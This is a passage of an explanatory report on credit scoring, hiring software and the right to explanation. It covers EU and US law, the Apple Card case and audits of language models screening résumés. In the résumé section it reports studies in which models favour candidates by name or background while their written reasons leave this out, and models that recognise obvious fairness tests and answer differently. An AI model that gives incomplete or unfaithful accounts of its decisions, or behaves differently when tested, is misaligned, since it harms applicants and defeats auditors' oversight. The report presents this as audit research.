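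Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, nevertheless describes the outcome as a win for the data collectors. The right to more detail depends on whether a company based its decision about a contract decisively on the score. Both descriptions can be right, because the duty to explain is stricter than SCHUFA wanted but applies only when a customer's case meets this condition.

That could be difficult, since a refused customer does not normally see how the bank used her score. Rijo adds that the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers, presumably including proof of how their scores were used. If courts had kept demanding such proof, the customer would have needed inside knowledge of the decision to get an explanation of it.

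The rulings received little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model they concern. Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts", 2026) argues that overlooking them is a mistake and that they set a dangerous course for the future.

### From the explanation to a person who can change the result

The CJEU sees the explanation mainly as a way for people to use their rights to give their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it. They can hardly do either without knowing the reasons for the decision. In the invented example, a customer who learns that her address lowered her score might reply that she moved away a year ago, or that she has paid every phone bill for ten years, which the agency does not take into account.

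Under this arrangement, customers largely choose which decisions a person reviews. They are well placed to choose because they often know what the software has left out. But customers who don't object get no review, and objecting can take a lot of persistence. In the dispute over a €10-a-month contract, more than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the CJEU's judgment.

It also matters which company the person works for. If the agency's score is the decision, the agency would seem to be responsible for the human intervention that the GDPR provides for. An employee there can correct the customer's score, but she still needs the phone operator to give her a contract, and the operator probably cannot tell her what was wrong with the score.

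For loans, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive deals with part of this problem. Bauer and colleagues explain that when a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, member states must let consumers demand human intervention from the lender itself, including a clear explanation of the assessment. Consumers should also be able to request a review of the decision. The person explaining the refusal would then work for the company that can reverse it, but may still need the agency's help to understand the score.

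### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, a phrase the SCHUFA judgment interpreted broadly. If a loan officer gives a credit score some weight but often departs from it, the applicant may have no right under Article 15(1)(h) to an explanation of the score. The EU's AI Act could fill this gap.

The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation would have to say what the score contributed, even if an employee had the last word.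 (A separate provision, Article 14, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.)

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025). In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. For systems used in credit and hiring, the new date is 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so its start date is unchanged under the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates.

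But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can yet demand an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too. Both readings seem possible, so until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

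There is little official guidance so far. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and the final version is due by August 2027. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants guidelines on Article 86 itself. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the judgment in CK's case should also apply to Article 86, since both concern a right to explanation and "meaningful" information.

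BEUC wants explanations to give consumers enough information to recognise a possible violation of their rights, including discrimination, and complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. It also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked, and to give reasons whenever they refuse to provide one. These are a lobby group's proposals and may not be adopted. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that several member states have not yet appointed the authorities, so some consumers may have nowhere to send a complaint.

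### What CK could have learned about bias

The expert's examples of the data behind CK's score included sex and date of birth. With a proper explanation, she could therefore have learned whether her sex or age counted against her. The CJEU did not discuss whether the company was allowed to use them, because the Vienna court had not asked.

The GDPR would be of limited help here. It specially restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health, but sex and age don't count as sensitive data. CK would have had to rely on discrimination law, with the explanation as her evidence.

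Much would also depend on which counterfactual the company gave her. The customer in the invented example would have got her contract either with a better address or as a man. Both explanations truthfully describe how different data would have changed the result, and the CJEU did not specify which changes a company has to report. An agency would surely prefer to mention the address, so a customer who suspects discrimination should ask directly what would have happened if she had been a man.

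Even a complete answer would cover only her own score. She would not learn from it whether women in general get worse scores, or whether people from one ethnic group tend to live in the districts with the fewest points. Bauer and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which are about one person's score, from global ones, which describe how a model behaves on average over many cases. CK won the right to a local explanation. Bauer and colleagues think global explanations can help banking supervisors detect discriminatory patterns.

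The last item on the expert's list, a year of scores, comes closest to a global explanation. The expert wanted the scores to check the company's formula, but if they had also come with each person's sex, anyone could have used them to compare women's scores with men's. Because the scores are other people's data, a court or regulator would have to decide whether CK could see them. A regulator could also make the comparison without her, because the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work. Their staff have to keep it confidential.

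Comparing ethnic groups would also require data on ethnicity, which the 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes somewhat easier to use. Its new Article 4a allows companies to process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, and this permission now extends to lenders that use a system someone else built. Companies may do this only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

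They are also not allowed to give other parties access to the data, which could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor. The European Parliament and Council expressly stated that the permission does not oblige lenders who only use such systems to look for bias.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce reports on how the scores work, mainly so that consumers get truthful and useful explanations. A body with access to many people's scores and group membership could also average the contributions by group, as in the earlier example of home ownership.

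## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

CK had to go to court to get an explanation of her refusal. In the United States, refused applicants have had a right to know the reasons for decades under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed the Act in 1974, when lenders often gave women credit only if a man co-signed. It forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include sex, marital status, race, religion, national origin and age.

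Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender that refuses an application either to give its specific reasons or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must be the main ones that actually led to the refusal, and the official commentary on the regulation advises against giving more than four. The lender must name a factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But it does not have to explain how the factor counted against her, so a letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation.

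### From a score to a refusal letter

The commentary describes two ways to get reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. The lender may also use another method that gives similar results.

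For the invented lender in the first section, comparing the refused applicant with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP. The other comparison is with applicants who only just passed. If they had spent an average of 10 years at one address and missed an average of 0.4 payments, and 20% of them owned homes, their average score would be 622, compared with 589 for the refused applicant.

| Input | Points behind all applicants | Points behind those who just passed |
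|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 24 | 8 |
| Years at address | 12 | 16 |
| Missed payments | 7.5 | 9 |
| Total | 43.5 | 33 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces home ownership and length of residence, while the second produces length of residence and missed payments. Both letters would be accurate, but only the first would mention home ownership, which was the proxy in this example and also the one thing that could have got her the loan straight away. The lender could list all the inputs when there are only three, but if there were a hundred, its choice of comparison could determine whether the applicant ever hears about a proxy.

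For a complicated model, the lender can use SHAP or a similar method to estimate how much each input contributed to the model's output. It then combines related inputs, such as several measures of card debt, and translates the largest negative contributions into short phrases for the refusal letter. An error in the estimates would put the wrong reasons in the letter.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the explanations' accuracy. In a second circular in 2023, it added that a lender may not tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form if the real reason was something else.

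Circulars are not binding, and the CFPB can withdraw them without consulting the public. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB rewrote other parts of Regulation B in 2026 but did not change the provision on refusal notices, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for lawyers.

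### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card credit card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and on what terms. In November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property together. He blamed a "black box algorithm", according to PYMNTS's *Apple, Goldman Cleared Of Unlawful Lending Discrimination Claims*. Goldman Sachs replied that the algorithm considered only creditworthiness and not gender, age or race.

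Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, replied to Hansson that his credit limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. He added that it was hard to reach a human who could correct this, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

The bank had not refused either woman a card, so it did not have to give them reasons. A customer service agent could not explain the difference in limits to Hansson, and customers had to wait six months to appeal their limits. Within days of the complaints, the bank reviewed both women's files, raised their limits to match their husbands' and dropped the waiting period.

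New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed customers who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the launch and the first complaints. They used regression analysis, which can estimate whether women and men get different results when their other characteristics are the same.

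Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The regulator found no evidence of intentional discrimination and no violation of the rules on disparate impact.

The bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator, naming factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. None of the factors was unlawful. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or because one had several credit cards and the other had only one.

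These explanations helped to clear the bank, but could not have done so alone. If the bank had secretly lowered every woman's limit, it could still have pointed to a woman's debts or short credit history. The comparison of 400,000 applicants made such a practice unlikely, and the explanations then addressed the individual cases that had raised suspicion. A company can make an after-the-fact explanation look innocent, so an explanation from a company under suspicion proves little until someone checks it against the model and its decisions.

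The regulator's comparison could also miss a difference between men's and women's average credit limits. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $10,000 to anyone named on a mortgage and $2,000 to everyone else, and that 70% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants are named on one (these numbers are invented). Men would get $7,600 on average and women $5,200, but a regression that compares people with the same mortgage status would show no difference.

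Whether such a gap is acceptable depends on how well the mortgage predicts repayment and whether another criterion would work equally well. The regulator did not publish the average limits for women and men, or a full list of the characteristics it held equal, so readers cannot tell how large the overall gap was. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality, because income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination.

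### What the regulator said about transparency

The regulator was more critical of how the bank had treated its customers. The bank could explain its decisions to the regulator but had not explained them to the people they affected. It had been under pressure to launch the card by a set date and seemed unprepared for applicants who were surprised by their limits. The regulator thought a quicker way to appeal would have made customers feel more fairly treated.

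Apple's website now describes the data that the bank uses. In June 2020 the companies started a programme called Path to Apple Card, which gives some refused applicants a list of steps, such as paying off overdue debts. Those who complete the steps get a card. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had succeeded. The list is more useful than an ordinary counterfactual explanation because the bank commits to a different result if the applicant completes the steps.

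The complaints led the bank to do a quick review, but they were not a good guide to which decisions needed one. Almost everyone who complained to the regulator did so because earlier applications had led them to expect better terms. People used to being turned down were presumably less surprised, so they may have been less likely to complain even if they had better grounds.

### The federal rule that removed disparate impact

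The New York regulator checked for disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. Regulation B had provided for disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful one could not reasonably meet equally well.

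The CFPB abolished the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. The agency argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act has only ever prohibited intentional discrimination.

Its main argument is about wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. But ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, which the CFPB takes to refer to the lender's motives. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, based the effects test only on reports by congressional committees.

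The CFPB also fears that the effects test encourages lenders to consider race to even out their results, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. It adds that liability for disparate impact could burden developers and users of AI models that might give more people access to credit.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics point out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. In 1976, when Congress was extending ECOA to race and other characteristics, a Senate committee cited that case and wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

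Critics also make two arguments from the laws themselves:

- When courts set punitive damages under ECOA, they consider how far the violation was intentional. This suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB replies that intentional conduct comes in degrees.
- The part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans does not mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to it. The CFPB replies that the same part contains an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless without liability for disparate impact. It finds no such exemption in ECOA.

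Lower courts have not settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have accepted such claims without analysing ECOA's text, and two more have assumed without deciding that ECOA allows them. The Supreme Court later set aside one of the two judgments that accepted them, on other grounds. Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, and judges do not have to defer to the CFPB's interpretation, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

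Two lawsuits aim to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the others include BLDS, which does statistical analysis for clients such as banks, and SolasAI, which develops software. Both presumably stand to lose business if lenders stop testing for disparate impact.

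The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. In a later post, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the deadline for the last written arguments and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. Rouzer (2026) announced the second lawsuit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations filed it on 29 October.

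Other federal agencies have also abandoned disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing it in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

### The laws that still cover unequal outcomes

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about mortgages and other home loans. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, applicants may be able to rely on state law. NCLC considers the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York particularly strong. On the day the CFPB published its rule, the regulator that had investigated the Apple Card wrote to remind lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break New York law.

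New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decision-making apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule in September 2026. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports that the association objects to letting challengers use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. The association also argues that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids.

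### What an explanation can still prove

The new federal commentary bars lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies if the criteria are "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a protected group. This changes how useful an explanation is as evidence, depending on what it reveals.

If a faithful explanation shows that an applicant's sex lowered her score, it is still strong evidence of discrimination. If it shows that the model penalised graduates of a women's college, a close proxy for sex, she would also have to show that the lender intended to disadvantage women. A model can learn such a pattern from its data without anyone intending it, so the question is who chose the inputs and whether anyone noticed the problem and did not correct it.

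For the invented lender that favours home owners, explanations would reveal even less. They would show that renters lose points, which is not unlawful in itself. The lender could once have had to justify its rule because of its impact ratio of 0.57. Under the new Regulation B it would not have to, although the ratio could still matter for a home loan or in a state such as New York.

Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) predicts that discrimination claims will depend on evidence of intentional bias, such as emails and other documents. A lender's own analysis of its model could become such evidence. If its analysts report that an input works mainly as a stand-in for race and the lender keeps using it, a refused applicant could argue that the discrimination is now intentional. The CFPB declined to say what evidence would be enough and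 left this to the courts.

Lenders may therefore be tempted not to look for discrimination. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate the make-up of their applicant pool to check for it. The CFPB declined to give guidance on this, though the law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), takes the agency's answer as a signal that they may. The firm's better reason for advising lenders to keep monitoring their results is that they can still face claims under state law and the Fair Housing Act.

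The rule also makes it easier for a lender to use an explanation to clear itself of discrimination. In 2021 Goldman Sachs had to satisfy the regulator both that it did not intend to discriminate and that its results did not have an unlawful disparate impact. Under the new federal rule, only intent would matter. An explanation that included no protected characteristic or obvious proxy would do much to show that the lender did not intend to discriminate, even if women did much worse overall. Statistics might still help to prove intent, for example by showing that a lender applied its criteria inconsistently.

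### Models that need no separate explanation

All this makes the explanations that lenders produce themselves more important. If lenders used readable models, as Rudin proposes for all high-stakes decisions, others could check the reasons in a refusal letter against the model's calculation.

Rudin's main evidence from lending is a competition that FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, held with Google and several universities in 2018. FICO provided data on about 10,000 applicants for a line of credit secured on their homes. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. They were supposed to build an unreadable model and then explain it.

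Rudin's team decided that a readable model would be enough. The team sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and the use of existing credit, calculated a score for each group and combined the ten scores into a probability. The model was less accurate than the best unreadable models the team tried, but by under 1%, a difference that could be due to chance. FICO gave the team a special award.

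Rudin also argues more generally that many different models often predict about equally well for the same problem, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. On this view, a lender should seriously look for a readable model before assuming that it needs an unreadable one.

The competition is good evidence that readable models can work in lending, but the data suited them. Experts had already condensed each credit history into 23 meaningful numbers, so a complicated model had less of an advantage. One of these numbers was a risk estimate that combined other risk indicators, so an applicant could not have fully traced her result back to her payments.

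A broader comparison supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of readable model against seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable models add up separate contributions from the inputs, much like the invented lender's formula, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line.

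A bank cannot tell from an average over 20 data sets how much accuracy it would lose, and even a small loss can be expensive for a bank with millions of customers. Lenders may also worry that applicants will manipulate a model they understand. This is a problem if applicants can improve their chances through superficial changes, but an applicant who improves theirs by paying bills on time becomes a better risk.

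A readable model can also still produce very unequal results, as the invented lender's one-line formula does.

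## Language models that screen résumés

Readable models suit credit files, but résumés are mostly free text, and some employers now use language models to screen them. The explanations these models generate are usually fluent and refer to real details, but they may leave out the factors that determined the result.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé twice, once under the name Tamika Williams (she/her) and once under Todd Baker (he/him). The job was in IT, with more than 200 applicants for 20 interviews. The model accepted Williams and rejected Baker. Both answers mentioned twenty years of experience, a military background and a poorly presented résumé. Williams's experience outweighed the presentation, but the presentation and background counted against Baker. Neither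 answer mentioned race or sex, and a recruiter who saw only one of them would probably have found it sensible.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways a stated reason can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. If the names changed the result for Williams and Baker, both reasons were incomplete. A single pair cannot establish that the names changed the result, because a language model may give different answers to the same question, so researchers compare many pairs.

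### How a paired test works

The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to employers. For a language model it works like this:

1. The researcher takes a job advertisement and writes a candidate profile for it.
2. A copy of the profile gets a different name, or another cue to the candidate's identity, and stays the same in every other respect.
3. The model judges each version separately under the same instructions.
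4. After many such pairs, the researcher subtracts one group's acceptance rate from the other's.
5. A statistical test checks whether the pairs with different answers lean towards one group more than chance would explain.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made four pairs of résumés for each of 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. Each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Fourteen models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a phone interview.

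OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of the pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of them and only the Black-named candidate in 443. If the names had made no systematic difference, these pairs would have split roughly evenly. Pairs with matching answers don't affect the gap in acceptance rates, which is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

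### The reversal between model generations

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the oldest model in the test and the only one that significantly favoured White names. Gao and colleagues compare their results with a large field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies, in which human employers also favoured White names.

| Who decided | Gap in percentage points | Favoured names |
|---|---|---|
| Human employers | 1.6 | White |
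| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 2.12 | White |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0.61 | Black |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 3.01 | Black |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 0.14 | no clear difference |

Of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, although two of those results do not hold after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for gender are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Amazon's earlier model was biased against women, but an auditor who looked only for bias against women would have missed most of what Gao and colleagues found.

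Only one of the fourteen models dates from 2023, which limits the evidence for a change between generations. The gaps also understate how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it accepted only the Black-named candidate in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and only the White-named candidate in roughly 1,460. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names, or noise in close cases, but they would still matter to the candidates.

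Part of the explanation is probably post-training, in which developers train a finished text predictor further to follow instructions and social norms. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten models before and after this step. Post-training made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the disadvantage of disabled candidates.

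Across all the post-trained models in the study, women were accepted 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier experiments, human employers responded positively to Black candidates 32% less often and to disabled candidates 41% less often.

The models without post-training hardly responded to qualifications either, so their small gaps are not evidence of good judgement. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so the content of post-training presumably matters more than whether a model receives it. The one model family with fully open training data fits this idea. Its post-training examples on safety mentioned disability less often than race or gender, and the difference was largest among texts that argued for equal treatment.

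The newest models may have smaller gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. But their instructions were short and gave little detail about the employer, and a model that passes such a test can still fail in realistic conditions.

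### Realistic job details and the return of bias

Karvonen and Marks showed this with 111 real résumés of IT workers. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gaps in four openly available models were about two points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

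Adding details from Meta's page raised the gap in Mistral Small from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the page's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed much the same when they deleted it.

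Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering made the racial gap disappear. It came back when the instructions added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to stand in for Claude 4 Sonnet here, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

A vendor could therefore test its product honestly, find no bias and sell it to an employer whose job description causes the bias to reappear. A paired test is much more informative if it uses the same instructions and company details that the employer will use.

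### What the written reasons disclosed

Where the models' decisions were significantly biased, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o read it. They found no mention of either as a factor. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge the effect of identity on any of them.

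This search could find only the kinds of bias that the researchers had thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other kinds. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. Software then writes versions of many applications with and without each factor. It reports a hidden bias if the factor shifts decisions significantly in one direction and appears in the stated reasons in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

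Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority religions. It mentioned religion in its reasons for only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one case, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio too serious a concern in one version of the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other.

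In hiring, five of the seven models tested favoured women, and five favoured candidates with Black-associated names or affiliations, by about 3 to 5 points. The method also found factors that fewer people would think to test. One model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish for a software job that did not require it, and three favoured loan applicants with better English. Good English looks more like a proxy for national origin in a loan application than in hiring, where it may be useful for some jobs.

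To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to apply certain biases without mentioning them. The method found 34 of the 40 biases. Its main weakness is that it tests only what the first language model proposes. It can also miss a reason that cites a proxy, such as a hobby associated with one group, instead of the group itself.

Models also differ a lot in how much they disclose. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. An auditor who relied on written reasons might therefore judge Grok most harshly, even if GPT-4.1 were equally biased.

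### Résumés without names

An employer might try to prevent bias by removing names from résumés. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They wrote 100 neutral résumés without names and made 40 versions of each, for 4,100 résumés in total. The versions listed languages, activities, voluntary work and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women.

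The models the researchers tested could nearly always identify which group a résumé was meant to suggest. They inferred ethnicity mainly from languages. One model still identified ethnicity almost perfectly when the researchers left only the languages in, but when they removed the languages, its score fell from about 0.97 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models inferred gender from activities, voluntary work and hobbies, such as building computers or baking.

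However, deleting the languages would not be enough. Tan and colleagues always removed them last, so they never tested how much the other details revealed on their own. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every résumé the same language entry and varied only the descriptions of community work and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% with the faintest cues.

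A language model can recognise a candidate's background without using it. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, the average score difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Weerts and colleagues draw this distinction in EU law, between proxy capacity and proxy use.

Tan and colleagues found differences in outcomes when 18 models judged résumés, both in direct comparisons and by scoring them one at a time. Chinese and Caucasian men generally came out ahead, and Malay and Indian women tended to rank near the bottom. Some of this could reflect skills, since an activity such as a robotics club may be relevant to a technical job. But when the résumés differed only in the languages listed, the Chinese version won most often with all four models tested, even though none of the jobs required a particular language.

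The Singapore study's results seem to differ from the American ones, in which most newer models favoured Black candidates. Post-training may have concentrated on groups that Americans often discuss, which would also fit the effect of post-training on disabled candidates. That is only a guess, and the Singapore study used different cues, which could also explain the difference.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether models became fairer when they had to write a short reason before deciding. The table shows the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

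| Task | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Individual scores | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The gap grew slightly in both tasks, so asking for explanations may amplify bias. The evidence for this is weak, because some models improved while others got worse, and no test for a consistent direction was significant. It is much clearer that asking for explanations does not reliably correct bias. Karvonen and Marks's experiment also supports this, since reasoning removed the gap only until the job became more selective.

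### Salaries and the wording of a résumé

Most of these tests measure who gets an interview or a better score. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups.

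When the models considered the whole profile, all five gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The difference appeared whether the researchers told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure or as a senior expert with training in fairness.

This does not contradict the finding that many newer models are more likely to select women than men for interviews, because the models and cues were different. But an employer cannot assume that a system that is fair about interviews is also fair about pay.

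The male and female versions differed in their descriptions of the candidate as well as in names and pronouns. One might describe a "technical lead" and the other a "people manager". To separate these effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and combined each set of names and pronouns with each style of description. The male-associated wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role tested. Male names and pronouns clearly raised it in four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A test that changed only the names would have missed the effect of the wording.

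The recommendations for women also contained more words about warmth and fewer about assertiveness. Most of this difference followed the words the researchers had put into the résumés, though it looks like a stereotype the model added. Written reasons can therefore suggest the wrong source of a bias, as well as hide a bias.

### How a paired test can mislead

Paired tests have problems of their own. Chen and Xiao asked models to choose between two résumés that did not differ in job-related qualifications. When the models had to pick one, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39, far below the usual warning sign of 0.8. When they could call it a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination vanished. Much of it had come from the order of the résumés, because models often picked whichever came first. (Tan and colleagues allowed ties and tested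 both orders, so this criticism applies less to their direct comparisons.)

Models may also behave differently if a test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under different names and later asked them what the request was for. When given no suggested answers, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they always ranked the four candidates equally.

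When Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models gave that answer only 2% of the time, and there was still no clear demographic gap. This suggests that the null result was not just due to the models detecting a test. The hiring tests were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one in an earlier study, but the lending and medical tests were not.

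It also helps to include pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better, because a model that chose at random would treat all groups equally and could do very well on a fairness test alone. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, create such pairs by adding or removing qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time.

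The same technique could help auditors check whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones. If the stated reason for rejecting a candidate is that they lack a certain programming language, an auditor can add that language to the résumé and see whether the decision changes. One unchanged decision would not prove the stated reason false, because the candidate might have other weaknesses, but a factor that hardly ever changes the decision is unlikely to be the real reason.

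### Finding and editing race and gender inside a model

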